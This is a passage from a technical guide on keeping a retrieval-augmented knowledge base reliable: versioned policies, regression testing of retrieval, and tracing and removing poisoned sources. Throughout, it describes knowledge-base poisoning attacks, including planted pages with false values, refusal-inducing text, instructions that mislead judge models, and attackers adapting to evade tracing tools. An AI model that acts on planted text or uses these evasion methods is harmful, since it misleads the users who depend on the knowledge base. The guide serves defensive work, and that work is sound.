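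The operator should keep superseded documents in the index and use the filter to exclude them when they don't apply. The system filters for the date the question concerns, or for today's date if the question gives none, and includes the validity period in the prompt so that the answer can state when the rule applied. A question about how the hotel cap has changed needs all editions, each labelled with its period. But if an employee asks about "my trip" without giving a date, the system should ask for it, because today's cap may differ from the one that applied to the trip.

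The system should also follow links only as far as the edition that applied on the relevant date. If it always followed them to the end of the chain, it would replace the 2023 edition with the 2026 one and answer the question about March 2024 incorrectly.

For an audit, the operator may need to record both when each rule applied and when the system received it. Suppose the travel office announces on 10 March that the cap has been 160 euros since 1 March. An answer of 150 euros on 5 March was wrong under the new rule but agreed with everything the system held at the time. Databases have long supported recording both dates, an arrangement called bi-temporal storage. Yadav's system keeps retired facts so that it can answer questions about earlier dates, but Yadav did not test that ability.

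A document that was wrong from the start needs a different label. If the 2023 edition contained a misprint, closing its validity period in 2026 would leave the misprint as the official answer for every earlier trip. The travel office should mark that edition as withdrawn and issue a corrected text with the original start date. The filter can then exclude the faulty edition from search results for any date, while auditors can still find it.

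## Testing retrieval quality over time

The search may miss the current hotel policy even when the operator has signed every document, verified every vector and recorded every end date, for example if a filter misreads a date. To find such faults, the operator has to ask questions whose correct passages are known and check what the search returns.

### Building the reference query set

The procedure has five steps:

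1. Collect a few hundred real questions from the system's logs and remove personal details.
2. Add questions that the logs contain too rarely: high-stakes ones, ones about recently changed documents, and ones that the knowledge base cannot answer.
3. Have someone who knows the subject grade passages for each question, for example 2 for a passage that answers it, 1 for one that helps and 0 for the rest. Look for candidates with a word search as well as the embedding search, because otherwise the grades will cover only what the current system already finds.
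4. Record a baseline. For each question, save its vector and the identifiers, text hashes and scores of its results, along with the versions of the model, index and settings.
5. Rerun the questions after every ingestion batch, re-embedding, index rebuild and model change.

The unanswerable questions help detect planted text. If the company has no rule on renting private flats, a search for such a rule should return only loosely related pages. If a page that states a rule suddenly ranks first, someone has added it.

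A policy change can make the grades wrong overnight, so someone should be responsible for updating them. When the travel office publishes the 2026 hotel policy, the 2023 edition's grade should drop from 2 to 0 for questions about the present and stay at 2 for questions about trips in 2024. The travel office knows best which edition applies, so it should update the grades whenever it publishes a new one. One person should also maintain the whole set, and the indexing software should notify that person whenever the hash of a graded passage changes. Access to the set should be limited, since an attacker who knows the questions can avoid them.

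### What to measure

Recall@k shows whether the relevant passages appear in the first k results but ignores their order. Normalised discounted cumulative gain, or nDCG@k, gives more credit for relevant passages near the top:

DCG@k = grade₁ / log₂ 2 + grade₂ / log₂ 3 + … + gradeₖ / log₂(k + 1)

nDCG@k = DCG@k / (DCG@k of the best possible order)

Suppose the search for the hotel cap returns a travel FAQ, the 2026 policy and a page about parking. A week later, a planted page ranks above all three.

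| Place | Weight | First week (grade) | Second week (grade) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | FAQ (1) | Planted page (0) |
| 2 | 0.631 | 2026 policy (2) | FAQ (1) |
| 3 | 0.500 | Parking (0) | 2026 policy (2) |
| DCG@3 | | 2.262 | 1.631 |

The best order puts the policy first and the FAQ second, for a DCG of 2.631. The nDCG@3 is therefore 0.86 in the first week and 0.62 in the second, while Recall@3 is 1 in both. Some programs use 2^grade − 1 in place of the grade, so scores are comparable only if they use the same formula. For an unanswerable question, the best possible DCG is 0 and nDCG is undefined, so the operator has to score those questions separately.

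Measures of ranking and recall can diverge sharply. In a development test reported in *Submitted and Diagnostic Analysis of Full-Text Temporal Retrieval for LongEval-Sci*, Wu and Yang (2026) re-ranked the top results of a word search by date, using badly calibrated weights. nDCG@10 fell from 0.330 to 0.009, but Recall@1000 stayed at 0.9245 because the list still contained the same documents.

Three further measurements need no relevance grades.

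One measure of retrieval quality is how well approximate search agrees with exact search. Most large indexes save time by comparing a query with only some of the vectors, so they can miss a close match. To check for this, the operator can also compare the query with every vector and count how many of the exact top ten the normal search returned. For 500 queries and 100,000 chunks, this takes 50 million comparisons, which a laptop can do in seconds.

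Result overlap is the share of a question's top k results that stay the same after a change. A low overlap means the results changed, which may be an improvement.

The share of results with valid provenance is the percentage whose signature verifies and whose text matches the recorded hash. With 500 questions and ten results each, three unsigned pages would lower this share only from 100% to 99.94%, so the operator should read the list of failures as well as the percentage. A page signed by a malicious insider would still count as valid.

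### Locating a fault

When the scores drop, the operator can combine these measurements with the saved baseline to find out which part of the system changed.

| Fault | Agreement of approximate with exact search | Questions embedded again | Text of the affected passages | Vectors recomputed from that text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search structure | Falls | Same vectors as before | Unchanged | Match the stored ones |
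| Query embedding | About the same | Different vectors | Unchanged | Match |
| Text | About the same | Same | Added, edited or deleted | Match |
| Stored vectors | About the same | Same | Unchanged | Do not match |

For example, if the hotel policy ranks first in an exact search but is missing from the normal one, its text and vector are fine and the index has probably lost the links to it. A stale vector fits two rows of the table because the text has changed and the recomputed vector differs from the stored one. Zhao and colleagues used exact search throughout their migration study so that index errors could not distort the comparison between embedding models.

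If nothing in the table has changed, the cause is probably a filter or a re-ranker (a second model that reorders the search results). The operator should save the results from before and after re-ranking, because re-rankers can introduce errors of their own. *FRESCO* (An, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested existing re-rankers on evidence that changes over time and found that they strongly favoured older documents with rich content, even when the facts in them were obsolete. Better instructions improved results on changing facts by up to 27%.

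### Is the drop larger than chance?

Suppose 425 of 500 questions had their relevant passage in the top ten before an index rebuild. After the rebuild, 30 of those questions lost it and 15 others gained it, so the share fell from 85% to 82%.

Because both runs used the same questions, the operator can ignore the 455 whose results did not change and apply a sign test to the other 45. If the rebuild made losses and gains equally likely, those 45 would behave like coin tosses. The p-value is then the probability of a split at least as uneven as 30 to 15, in either direction, which is 0.036. Treating the two runs as separate samples of 500 questions would give a p-value of about 0.20, and the operator might dismiss the drop.

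The p-value helps judge whether users' other questions are likely to get worse too, treating the 500 questions as a sample of them. The 30 losses did happen, and rerunning the search would give the same results, so an operator who finds the fire-safety rule among them should restore it whatever the p-value.

For nDCG, which can change by any amount, the operator can calculate the change in each question's score, then randomly flip the signs of these changes in each of several thousand trials. The p-value is the share of trials in which the average change is at least as far from zero as the observed average.

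### Changes that an average hides

Gains and losses can also cancel out. Ning and Li (2026) measured this in *Same Agent, Different Answers* with a question-answering system that searched a web collection split into seven parts. The system first had access to one part, then to all seven, while the language model, prompt and number of retrieved documents stayed the same. It answered 400 questions from Natural Questions twice in each condition.

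Accuracy fell by only 1.5 percentage points, because the system lost a correct answer in 46 of 800 comparisons but gained one in 34. On 40 of the 400 questions, the two answers before the expansion agreed with each other, as did the two afterwards, but the second pair gave a different fact from the first. For 35 of these questions, none of the four answers matched the reference wording, so the change did not affect the accuracy score. On 200 questions from another set, TriviaQA, accuracy rose by 1.25 points and the answers to five questions changed in this way.

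The repeated answers matter because a language model's answers vary even when the index does not. Two answers agreed in meaning 89.1% of the time when they came from the same condition and 78.9% of the time when they came from different conditions. Only the difference of about ten points is due to the larger collection. An operator who asked each question once before and once after the change would see 21% of the answers differ and overestimate the effect by a factor of two. Repeated searches, by contrast, returned the same documents in the same order every time, so comparing search results takes less work and is less ambiguous than comparing answers.

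Ning and Li recommend auditing releases in this way, with at least two answers per question and version and a manual review of important changes. They did not test the audit as a rule for approving releases. Their experiment made the collection seven times larger, a far larger increase than in a normal update, and the system was slightly more accurate without retrieval. Small updates to a well-tuned system would probably change fewer answers.

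### Alarms for single questions

A targeted attack is even harder to see in an average. If an attacker makes the system lose the right passage for 3 of the 500 questions, the share of successful questions falls by 0.6 percentage points and the average nDCG falls by at most 0.006. With three losses and no gains, the sign test gives a p-value of 0.25. A threshold for averages sensitive enough to detect this attack would cause constant false alarms.

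The operator therefore needs a list of watched questions, on which a single change can trigger an alarm. It should include the questions where a false answer would do most harm, each in several wordings. Specific alarm conditions work better than an alarm for any change in the results, which would be useless after a large update. In Ning and Li's experiment, no question kept the same eight documents, and on average only 1.19 of the eight stayed.

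| Condition on a watched question | Fault it can reveal | Harmless explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The passage that settles the question leaves the top three | Altered or stale vector, or several planted pages | A better new document |
| A result has no valid provenance record | Planted text from an outsider | Someone forgot to record a genuine document |
| A new document enters the top three | Planted text from an insider | An ordinary update |
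| Results change although the operator changed nothing | Tampering with the index | A hosted embedding service changed its model |

A signed page with the 500-euro cap might rank first, with the genuine policy second. Of these four conditions, only the arrival of a new document would raise an alarm, so someone has to read new documents that rank high for watched questions. This is feasible after each batch for fifty watched questions, but not for all 500 questions.

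These alarms cover only the questions on the list. An attacker who targets a question that isn't on it can evade all of them except the provenance check, which the operator can run on every search.

### Planting test documents in a copy

An operator can find out whether the alarms work by planting text deliberately, in a copy of the index that users cannot reach:

1. Copy the index with its provenance records and settings.
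2. Write test documents that cover different faults, such as an unsigned page with a false hotel cap, a signed one, a copy of a policy with one changed number, and an old edition with a new date. Alter a few vectors as well.
3. Send the documents through the normal admission process and note which ones it stops.
4. Put the rest directly into the copied index, run the reference queries and note which alarms go off.
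5. Delete the copy, and check that none of the test documents' identifiers exist in the working index.

The fourth step matters because a good admission check would otherwise leave nothing for the alarms to detect. A small test gives only a rough estimate of the detection rate. If the alarms catch 18 of 20 test documents, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 68% to 99%. The estimate also applies only to attacks like the ones the operator thought of.

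*When Knowledge Changes* (2026) uses a related method, metamorphic testing. The tester changes the documents in a known way and checks whether the system's behaviour changes accordingly, so the tester does not need a correct answer for every question. For the hotel policy, one rule could be that adding a page about parking must not change the answer about the cap, and another that changing the cap in the policy must change the answer.

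The researchers defined 11 kinds of change and applied them to five datasets. Between 4.9% and 10.2% of the tests broke a rule, and the standard measures of RAGAS, a widely used evaluation tool, did not detect these faults. The researchers made some changes in the index and others directly in the passages given to the language model, which helps separate retrieval faults from errors by the model. Combining re-ranking with more retrieved passages and a better language model resolved 43.1% of the faults. The framework is designed for ordinary changes to a collection, so these figures do not indicate how well it would detect an attack.

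### When the collection changes under the test

A retrieval system's score can fall because the system got worse or the test got harder. LongEval, an annual evaluation at the European conference CLEF, studies this problem by running the same search systems on successive snapshots of a collection. *LongEval at CLEF 2025* (Cancellieri, El-Ebshihy et al., 2025) describes the 2025 edition, in which 19 teams took part. For the web task, the French search engine Qwant provided monthly snapshots. Teams could train on data from June 2022 to February 2023, and the organisers tested their systems on data from March to August 2023, with 14 million documents and 63,416 queries. The organisers inferred relevance from users' clicks.

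The systems stayed in roughly the same order over time, although their scores fell. Kendall's τ measures how well two rankings agree, with 1 for the same order and 0 for no relation. It was 0.930 between the March and May rankings and 0.893 between March and August. The nDCG@10 of a baseline that promoted documents judged relevant in earlier months fell 29%, from 0.529 in March to 0.374 in August. That of plain BM25 word search fell only 10%, from 0.282 to 0.254.

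In the science task, τ was only 0.500 between the snapshots for late 2024 and January 2025. One full-text BM25 system scored 0.102 on the first and 0.292 on the second without being retrained. Most of the queries in the second snapshot were new, so the higher score does not mean the system improved.

LongEval 2026, which CLEF describes as focused on scholarly search, used three snapshots from March to November 2025. Wu and Yang report the official scores for the BM25 baseline and their best system, which searched full texts and considered publication dates.

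| System | March–May | June–August | September–November |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 baseline, titles and abstracts | 0.270 | 0.236 | 0.140 |
| Full text with dates | 0.285 | 0.267 | 0.180 |

Wu and Yang's system lost 37% and the baseline lost 48%, so their system's lead over the baseline grew from 6% to 29%. Without the baseline, they would have seen only their system's loss. They report no paired significance tests, so part of the increase in the lead could be chance.

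An operator can run a BM25 search on the reference set at every test as a control, because BM25 does not use vectors. If only the embedding search gets worse, the likely cause is the vectors, the search structure or the query embedding. If both get worse, the documents or the grades have probably changed.

LongEval also shows how easily test scores can become hard to compare over time. According to *Replicability Measures for Longitudinal Information Retrieval Evaluation* (2024), only 124 queries appeared in all three parts of an earlier LongEval collection. For the 2025 edition, the organisers merged similar queries and unified the identifiers, so scores were no longer directly comparable with those from earlier editions. An operator should therefore keep a fixed core of questions with permanent identifiers and score new questions separately.

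### Grading facts instead of files

Relevance grades tied to particular files can become outdated even if the information still exists. *Still Fresh?* (Kuissi, Subrahmanyan and colleagues, 2026) examined this with 203 programming questions about LangChain, using documentation from ten code repositories as it stood in October 2024 and October 2025. Over that year, the main LangChain repository shrank from 11,037 chunks to 3,628, and its share of the relevant chunks fell from 51% to 25%.

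The researchers had a list of 640 facts needed to answer the questions. For each date, they searched for chunks that might support each fact and had a language model, Command A, judge whether they did. All but one of the facts still had support in 2025, often in a different repository. For a question about an error when loading PDF files, 92% of the relevant chunks came from LangChain in 2024, but in 2025 they came from six repositories.

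The study also ranked 14 retrieval methods at both dates. The two rankings agreed closely on Recall@50 (τ = 0.978), less closely on a version of nDCG@10 that rewards variety (0.846), and least on the share of facts covered by the first 20 results (0.692). A refreshed test can therefore still identify the better method. But no person checked the new judgments, and a stable ranking of methods does not mean any one system still answers every question.

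A company should store the required fact with each question, for example "the cap is 150 euros from 1 January 2026", and use it to find and grade passages after a reorganisation. Some public tests update the facts automatically. *RARE* (2025) mentions PAT-Questions, which refreshes its answers by querying the structured database Wikidata. *DRAGOn* (Chernogorskii, Averkiev and colleagues, 2025) generates new questions from a regularly updated collection of Russian news. An operator could also automate updates wherever a value also exists in a database, such as a payroll system. The database must be independent of the knowledge base, because questions generated from a poisoned document would treat the false value as correct.

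Grading by the required facts covered also reveals gaps that precision doesn't measure. In LongEval's 2026 task for RAG systems, one run described in *Candidate-Constrained Retrieval-Augmented Generation for LongEval-RAG* (2026) had a precision of 0.975 for the documents it cited but covered only 37% of the required facts.

### Disputed and missing grades

People disagree about which passages are relevant to a question. In *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Shelf Life of Test Collections*, Parry, Fröbe and colleagues (2025) had eight retrieval researchers regrade passages for a widely used 2019 test, with two assigned to each question. Their agreement with one another and with the original grades was only 0.15, on a scale where 1 means picking the same relevant passages. The ranking of search systems still hardly changed, with a correlation of 0.897, because the disagreements largely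 averaged out.

They do not average out on a single watched question, so for each one the operator should have two people agree on the passage that settles it and write down why.

Parry and colleagues also estimated that, because graders disagree, nDCG@10 scores above about 0.81 on this test are not meaningful. The best systems already scored 0.78 to 0.80, and some dropped noticeably under the new grades. The researchers suggest that tests can become less useful over time because developers gradually fit their systems to one group's opinions. An operator who tunes chunk sizes and weights on the reference set faces the same risk and should keep some questions out of all tuning.

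Missing grades are a bigger problem in a growing collection. Evaluation programs usually treat an ungraded passage as irrelevant, so a good new document lowers the score when it displaces an older one. Parry and colleagues note that the US standards institute NIST discourages use of a 2021 test collection for a related reason, which is that it had grown too much for the grades to cover. The operator should report the share of ungraded results next to each score and grade new arrivals before interpreting a drop.

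Nobody has graded relevant passages that no search has returned. In *Re:CAP*, Joshi, Bhathena and colleagues (2026) look for such passages without using grades. A language model lists the topics that the retrieved documents and the answer cover, then writes five new questions about aspects that seem to be missing. The same search engine runs those questions, and a model judges whether each new document adds a topic. The loop repeats up to three times. On four public question sets, 9 to 48% of the relevant documents the method recovered were outside the top 500 results of a BM25 search. In live systems at JPMorgan, where the researchers work, people judged that 73.9% of 180 recovered documents added information to the original answer.

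The method needs 250 to 500 model calls per question, so the researchers recommend running it on a sample of questions, typically before deploying a new index or embedding model. The number of gaps it finds is also a weak indicator of declining retrieval quality. Switching to a poorer search method raised the average by 0.28 gaps per question, only 1.5 times the normal variation between runs. The procedure also discards documents that contradict the answer, which an operator worried about planted or outdated text should keep and read first.

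### Language models as judges

Grading every new result by hand is slow, but language models can do much of it. *Jev-as-a-Judge for Brazilian Portuguese Information Retrieval* (2026) summarises earlier studies in which models judged relevance about as well as professional assessors and much better than crowd workers. In a large comparison, model grades and reference grades ranked search systems in nearly the same order on nDCG and Recall@100, although they differed on individual passages.

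Results are worse in specialised collections. *NormasTCU* (2026), an evaluation on a Brazilian Portuguese dataset, found that language models judged too many passages relevant. Their grades were adequate for comparing systems on nDCG@10 but not on Recall@10 or precision, the share of the first ten results that are relevant. Asking the models for a reason made the system rankings more stable but did not remove the bias.

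A model's grades are therefore reliable enough to compare two versions of an index on average, but not to trigger alarms on single questions, where one wrong grade matters. Generous grading also makes it easier for planted text to pass, because attackers write it to look relevant. A model that sees only the question and the 500-euro page is likely to give the page the top grade. The operator can let a model grade new results for ordinary questions and have people check a sample, but people should grade every new result for watched questions. The model should also see the required fact, so that it can give a page with the wrong cap a grade of 0.

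### How often to test

Testing after each change costs very little. At about 20 tokens each, 500 questions contain about 10,000 tokens, which would cost a tenth of a cent at $0.10 per million tokens. Running the set every night also makes sense. If nothing has changed since the previous night, the results should be identical, and any difference is worth investigating.

Human review is limited, so the operator needs a rule for when to use it. Wu and Yang propose weekly triggers for refreshing an index, and these could also be used to schedule reviews. The triggers fire when documents arrive at more than three times the rate of the first four weeks, or when at least 80% of the indexed documents are old and the live collection is at least 3% larger than the index. Over the three snapshots, they fired eight times, mostly because of bursts of new documents. The researchers could not test whether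 refreshing then improved results, because all their graded documents predated the test period.

Frequent tests also produce false alarms. With a threshold of p = 0.05, up to one in twenty harmless changes will look significant. Over twenty independent comparisons, the chance of at least one false alarm can reach 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Dividing the threshold by the number of comparisons, here to 0.0025, keeps the overall chance below 5% but makes real drops harder to detect. The split of 30 losses to 15 gains would no longer be significant; at least 33 of the 45 changed questions would have to be losses, a net fall of at least 4.2 points. A reasonable compromise is to read the lost questions whenever the p-value is below 0.05, but block a release only if the p-value is below the stricter threshold or a watched question fails.

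The operator should compare each run with the original baseline as well as the previous run. If ten updates each lower the score by half a point, each would probably pass a comparison with the previous run, but the total drop would be five points.

### What production logs add

The reference set contains the questions that the operator expected, so it can miss subjects that people ask about. If employees start asking about a new expense app, the scores can remain perfect while retrieval fails for most of those questions. Each month, someone should read a random sample of recent questions from the logs, with their results, and add the missing subjects to the changing part of the set.

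Retrieval logs can also help identify unusual documents. A passage retrieved for hundreds of unrelated questions may have been optimised against the embedding model. A page that ranks first for a sensitive subject within hours of being added should be checked, even if no monitored question covers that subject. Both patterns can have innocent explanations, such as a badly split chunk or a real policy change, so they should prompt a review rather than automatic deletion.

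User feedback is weaker evidence because it can miss false answers. Employees who get no answer tend to rephrase the question, which the logs record, but an employee who is confidently told the wrong hotel cap has no reason to complain until their expense claim is rejected. Clicks, which LongEval uses to infer relevance, have the same limitation because they show what users opened, not whether it was true.

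Testing retrieval quality over time requires a log of the identifier, text hash and rank of every passage that reached the model, together with the index version. If the log stores only the document's name, an investigator who opens that document a month later may read a different text from the one the model received.

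## Tracing and removing a bad source

On 16 May, an employee complains that the company refused to pay for a 400-euro hotel room, although its RAG system had told her that the cap was 500 euros. The retrieval log leads to a page that gives the false figure. Deleting that page would take a minute, but whoever planted it may have planted others, and the system may have copied the false cap elsewhere. A full investigation has seven steps:

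1. Find the logged answer, and save a copy of the index so that repairs don't destroy evidence.
2. Identify the passages that caused the answer, and keep them out of search results for now.
3. Follow their provenance records to a publisher, an account or a signing key.
4. List everything else from that source, including text derived from it.
5. Remove it all or restore an earlier state, and block the source so that the next crawl doesn't bring it back.
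6. Rebuild the affected vectors and clear the affected caches.
7. Ask the failed question again.

The same steps apply whether a user or something else finds the wrong answer. Besides users, *TracLLM* (2025) mentions fact-checking systems, defences that flag suspicious text, and developers' own tests as ways to find one.

### What the log must already contain

| Recorded beforehand | Purpose in the investigation |
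|---|---|
| Question, answer, time, model version and settings | Find the incident and repeat it |
| Complete prompt, with each passage's identifier, text hash and position | Establish what the model read |
| Full list of search results and the index version | Find planted passages that just missed the prompt |
| Publisher, signing key, uploading account and admission time of each document | Get from a passage to its source |
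| Parents of every chunk, summary, graph entry and cached answer | Find derived text |
| Every change to the knowledge base, with the old and new text | Undo one person's changes and keep everyone else's |

The log needs the complete prompt because a false claim can arrive outside the retrieved chunks, as it did through LightRAG's graph descriptions. It needs the text itself, not just a hash, because a hash can be used to verify the text but not to recover it. Prompts can contain personal details, so the operator should limit who can read the log and set a date for deleting entries. If entries are deleted after 30 days, the log won't help with an answer that someone questions two months later.

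### Repeating the answer without a passage

The most direct way to find the cause is to resend the saved prompt with one passage left out. A model's answers vary, so each version of the prompt needs several runs. If the system answers "500 euros" in nine of ten runs with a passage and in none without it, the answer depended on that passage.

This test fails when two planted pages make the same claim, because leaving out only one of them doesn't change the answer. The operator should therefore also run the test with all the passages that support the wrong answer left out at once.

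*Needle-in-RAG* (Cui and Liu, 2026) automates the search with a method called RAGCharacter. It finds the highest-ranked passage that contains the wrong answer, masks those words and asks the model again. If the wrong answer persists, it masks up to five passages one at a time, picks the one that matters most, and narrows the search to a sentence and then to a few words. It keeps that text masked and repeats the process if necessary, for at most three rounds by default. If five planted passages make the same claim, the search could therefore stop before finding them all.

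In tests with five published attacks and six models, 0 to 13% of the characters that RAGCharacter marked as planted on Natural Questions were outside the planted text, and 0 to 23% on MS MARCO. This precision is useful if an attacker has inserted one sentence into a genuine policy, because the operator can delete that sentence and keep the rest. The operator doesn't need it if the attacker wrote the whole page, because there is no reason to keep any of the text.

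One of the six models, gpt-5-mini, repeated a planted answer in 3 to 10% of cases and declined to answer in 88 to 97%. By default, RAGCharacter traces an answer only if it matches text in a passage, so it doesn't trace refusals. Operators should treat unexpected refusals as incidents too, since an attacker can design planted text to cause a refusal.

### RAGForensics

Replaying a prompt finds only the passages that were in it. If an attacker planted eight pages and the system retrieves five, deleting those five lets the other three move up. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, present a system called RAGForensics that keeps searching:

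1. Retrieve the five passages closest to the question.
2. Show a language model the question, the wrong answer and one passage at a time. Ask whether the passage tries to induce that answer, regardless of whether the answer is correct.
3. Set aside every passage that gets a yes, and search again without them.
4. Stop when the model has judged five passages harmless.

With eight planted pages in the top eight places, the first round would catch five and the second round the other three.

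The researchers tested RAGForensics against three attacks on Natural Questions, HotpotQA and MS MARCO. They used five planted passages per question and 50 wrong answers for each combination of attack and question set. RAGForensics classified 97.4 to 99.6% of passages correctly, missed at most 3.2% of the planted passages and wrongly flagged at most 2.7% of the genuine ones. It examines about five genuine passages per question, so at the 2.7% rate it would wrongly flag a genuine passage about once every seven investigations. Asking the answering model which passages it had used was less reliable, and missed 17 to 33% of the passages planted by the two versions of PoisonedRAG.

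### "Who Taught the Lie?"

Largely the same group then built a second system, RAGOrigin, which relies on measurements instead of a model's verdict (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025, *Who Taught the Lie?*). RAGOrigin first decides how far down the search results to look. It ranks all the texts by similarity to the question, divides them into groups of five, and gives the answering model one group at a time, checking whether the model gives the wrong answer. It stops once only half the groups tested so far have led to the wrong answer. If the first two groups do and the next two don't, RAGOrigin examines those 20 texts.

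It then measures three things for each text:

- S, the similarity of its vector to the question's vector
- Q, how probable a small language model finds the question after reading the text
- A, how probable that model finds the wrong answer after reading the text and the question

The three measures have different scales, so RAGOrigin subtracts the average from each and divides by the standard deviation. The responsibility score is the mean of the results:

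responsibility = (S + Q + A) / 3

For example, the 500-euro page might have standardised values of 1.1, 0.9 and 1.6, which give it a score of 1.2. A page about parking with values of −0.5, −0.9 and −0.7 would score −0.7. A clustering algorithm splits the scores into a high group and a low group, and RAGOrigin flags every text in the high group.

The method needs genuine texts for comparison when it splits the results. When the researchers examined only the first five results, it missed 35 to 80% of planted texts in six of nine attacks, probably because almost all the texts it had to split were planted.

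The main tests used five question sets with 2.7 to 8.8 million texts each, and 100 wrong answers for each attack on each set. RAGOrigin wrongly flagged at most 3% of the genuine texts it examined and missed less than 1% of the planted ones. Results were similar on a combined collection of 16.7 million texts and on ELI5, a set of questions that need long answers. A trace took about two seconds on eight high-end graphics processors.

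The researchers also retested RAGForensics. The table gives results on Natural Questions for five attacks that plant a false answer and four that make the system refuse to answer.

| Method and type of attack | Planted texts missed | Genuine texts flagged | Attack success after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAGForensics, false answers | 0–1% | 4–5% | 0% |
| RAGForensics, refusals | 61–80% | 0–2% | 68–93% |
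| RAGOrigin, false answers | 0% | 0–3% | 0% |
| RAGOrigin, refusals | 0% | 0–1% | 0% |

According to the researchers, instructions in the refusal texts misled the model that RAGForensics uses as its judge. RAGOrigin does not prompt a model to judge whether a text is harmful, so such instructions affect it less.

Neither system can trace untargeted attacks, which cause random wrong answers instead of a chosen one. RAGOrigin's clustering always produces a high-scoring group, even when nobody has planted anything. To rule out errors by the model itself, the researchers ask it the question without any documents and compare the answers. This check identified 97% of such errors, but it would wrongly clear planted text that repeats a mistake the model already makes.

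### Attackers who expect tracing

Each system's designers tested it against attacks meant to evade it. For RAGForensics, they added a sentence claiming that the planted text leads to the correct answer, or inserted the correct answer itself. RAGForensics still missed at most 4.7% of planted texts. For RAGOrigin, they diluted the planted text with a genuine passage, with planted text for another question, or with a string optimised to lower the scores. On Natural Questions, RAGOrigin missed almost no planted texts and wrongly flagged at most 4% of genuine ones. It also remained effective when an attack worked only if two planted texts appeared together.

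These results deserve caution because RAGForensics passed its designers' tests but failed against refusal attacks, even though nobody had designed those attacks to evade it. Work from 2026 adds little evidence on attackers who expect tracing. Cui and Liu compared RAGCharacter with both systems, but used published attacks. *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (2026) reports that its method, TRACE, detected planted text better and faster than RAGForensics, without needing to know the wrong answer.

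Two surveys give reasons to expect worse results in practice. *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (2026) warns that tracing can become less accurate when attackers paraphrase planted text or when genuine and planted documents support each other. *Protection Is Not One Event* (2026) finds that defences that appear successful routinely fail against attackers who adapt. An operator should therefore use tracing to decide which documents a person reads first, not to delete documents automatically.

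### From the passage to its source

A passage can cause a wrong answer without being malicious. For example, an outdated hotel policy would get a high responsibility score if the system gave the policy's old cap as the current one. *RAGuard* (2026) points out that a correct passage and a planted one can both be highly important to the same answer.

Attackers can also exploit the tracing system by filing false reports. If someone reports the correct cap of 150 euros as an error, RAGForensics will look for passages that support 150 euros and flag the genuine policy. RAGOrigin acknowledges this weakness and recommends that a person verify each report.

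The provenance record helps to distinguish these cases and to decide how much else to suspect.

| What the operator finds | Where to look next |
|---|---|
| No valid record | The account or crawler that added the document, and its other additions |
| Valid record, but the stored text has a different hash | The account that changed the text after admission |
| Valid signature on a false document | The publisher, who may have made a mistake or lost control of the key |
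| Text and record are sound, but the vector doesn't match | Everyone with write access to the index |

In the hotel case, the page has no valid record, and the change log shows that a contractor's account added it on 5 May. The operator then lists the account's other additions and searches the retrieval log for every answer that used them. The search also identifies other employees who may have received the false cap and need a correction.

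### Deleting a page, removing a source or restoring a snapshot

The contractor's account also added a correct parking page on 6 May and a false page about renting private flats on 12 May. Other staff updated the meal allowance on 3 May and the fire assembly point on 10 May. The operator has snapshots of the knowledge base and index from 1 May and 8 May.

| Repair on 16 May | Planted pages left | Genuine changes lost |
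|---|---|---|
| Delete the reported page | Flat rental | None |
| Remove everything the account added | None | Parking |
| Restore the 1 May snapshot | None | Meal allowance, parking, fire assembly point |
| Restore the 8 May snapshot | Hotel cap | Fire assembly point |

The 1 May snapshot predates the intrusion, so it contains neither the planted text nor any of the three genuine changes. The 8 May snapshot contains two of those changes but also the 500-euro page. Removing the account's documents is the best choice here, and the operator can restore the parking page once someone has checked it.

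If an intruder replaced the text of a genuine policy, the operator should restore the last verified version, because deleting the document would leave employees with no policy.

Restoring a snapshot makes more sense when an intruder could write directly to the index, since the provenance records may not cover those changes. The operator can restore the 1 May snapshot and then reapply the later changes from the change log, except the contractor's. Deletions need to be reapplied too, or withdrawn documents and erased personal data will return.

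Choosing a snapshot date is hard because the oldest planted page found so far shows only that the intrusion had begun by then. The operator should therefore verify the snapshot's hashes and vectors before trusting it. The experiments on RAGForensics and RAGOrigin removed individual passages, so they did not measure the effects of removing whole sources or restoring snapshots.

### Copies, summaries and graph entries

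Text derived from a bad document can remain after the document is deleted. Suppose the system used the 500-euro page to write a graph description of the hotel policy and a weekly summary, then used the summary to write an answer that it cached. If each record identifies its parents, the operator can find all three items by starting a list with the bad page and repeatedly adding every item that has a parent on the list, until nothing new appears. The first pass finds the description and the summary, and the second finds the cached answer.

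Some derived text, such as LightRAG's merged descriptions, combines content from bad and genuine sources. Deleting it would also discard the genuine content, so the system should rewrite it from the remaining documents.

If the records don't cover derived text, the safest option is to delete all summaries and graph entries that could have used the bad source and regenerate them from the cleaned collection. This takes many model calls but doesn't depend on recognising the false claim.

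Copies made by people are harder to find. An employee may have typed the 500-euro cap into an onboarding guide, which has its own valid record. A hash search finds only exact copies. An embedding search would return the guide but also every genuine page about hotel caps. Searching for "500" near "hotel" is a better start, and someone should read the results.

### Asking the question again

After the removal, the system should delete the removed chunks' vectors, compute new ones for any restored or rewritten text, and clear saved answers, search results and conversation histories that used the bad pages. The operator then asks the original question several times and in several wordings.

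After the bad source is removed, the system should answer 150 euros and cite the current policy. Checking only that the 500-euro answer is gone would also pass a system that refuses to answer. In *Prevented is Not Protected*, Dahal and Xiong (2026) compare answers from clean and poisoned collections, with and without each defence, and find that defences can stop some attacks but also introduce answers containing the attacker's claim. The operator should therefore rerun the whole reference query set with and without any filter added during the incident. Dahal and Xiong also distinguish answers that mention the claim from those that endorse it, which matters if the system now warns employees about the false cap.

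If the system still answers 500 euros, RAGForensics would attribute the error to something other than an attack. That conclusion is premature in a system that stores summaries or graph entries, because the false cap may still be in the new prompt. The operator should read that prompt before ruling out an attack.
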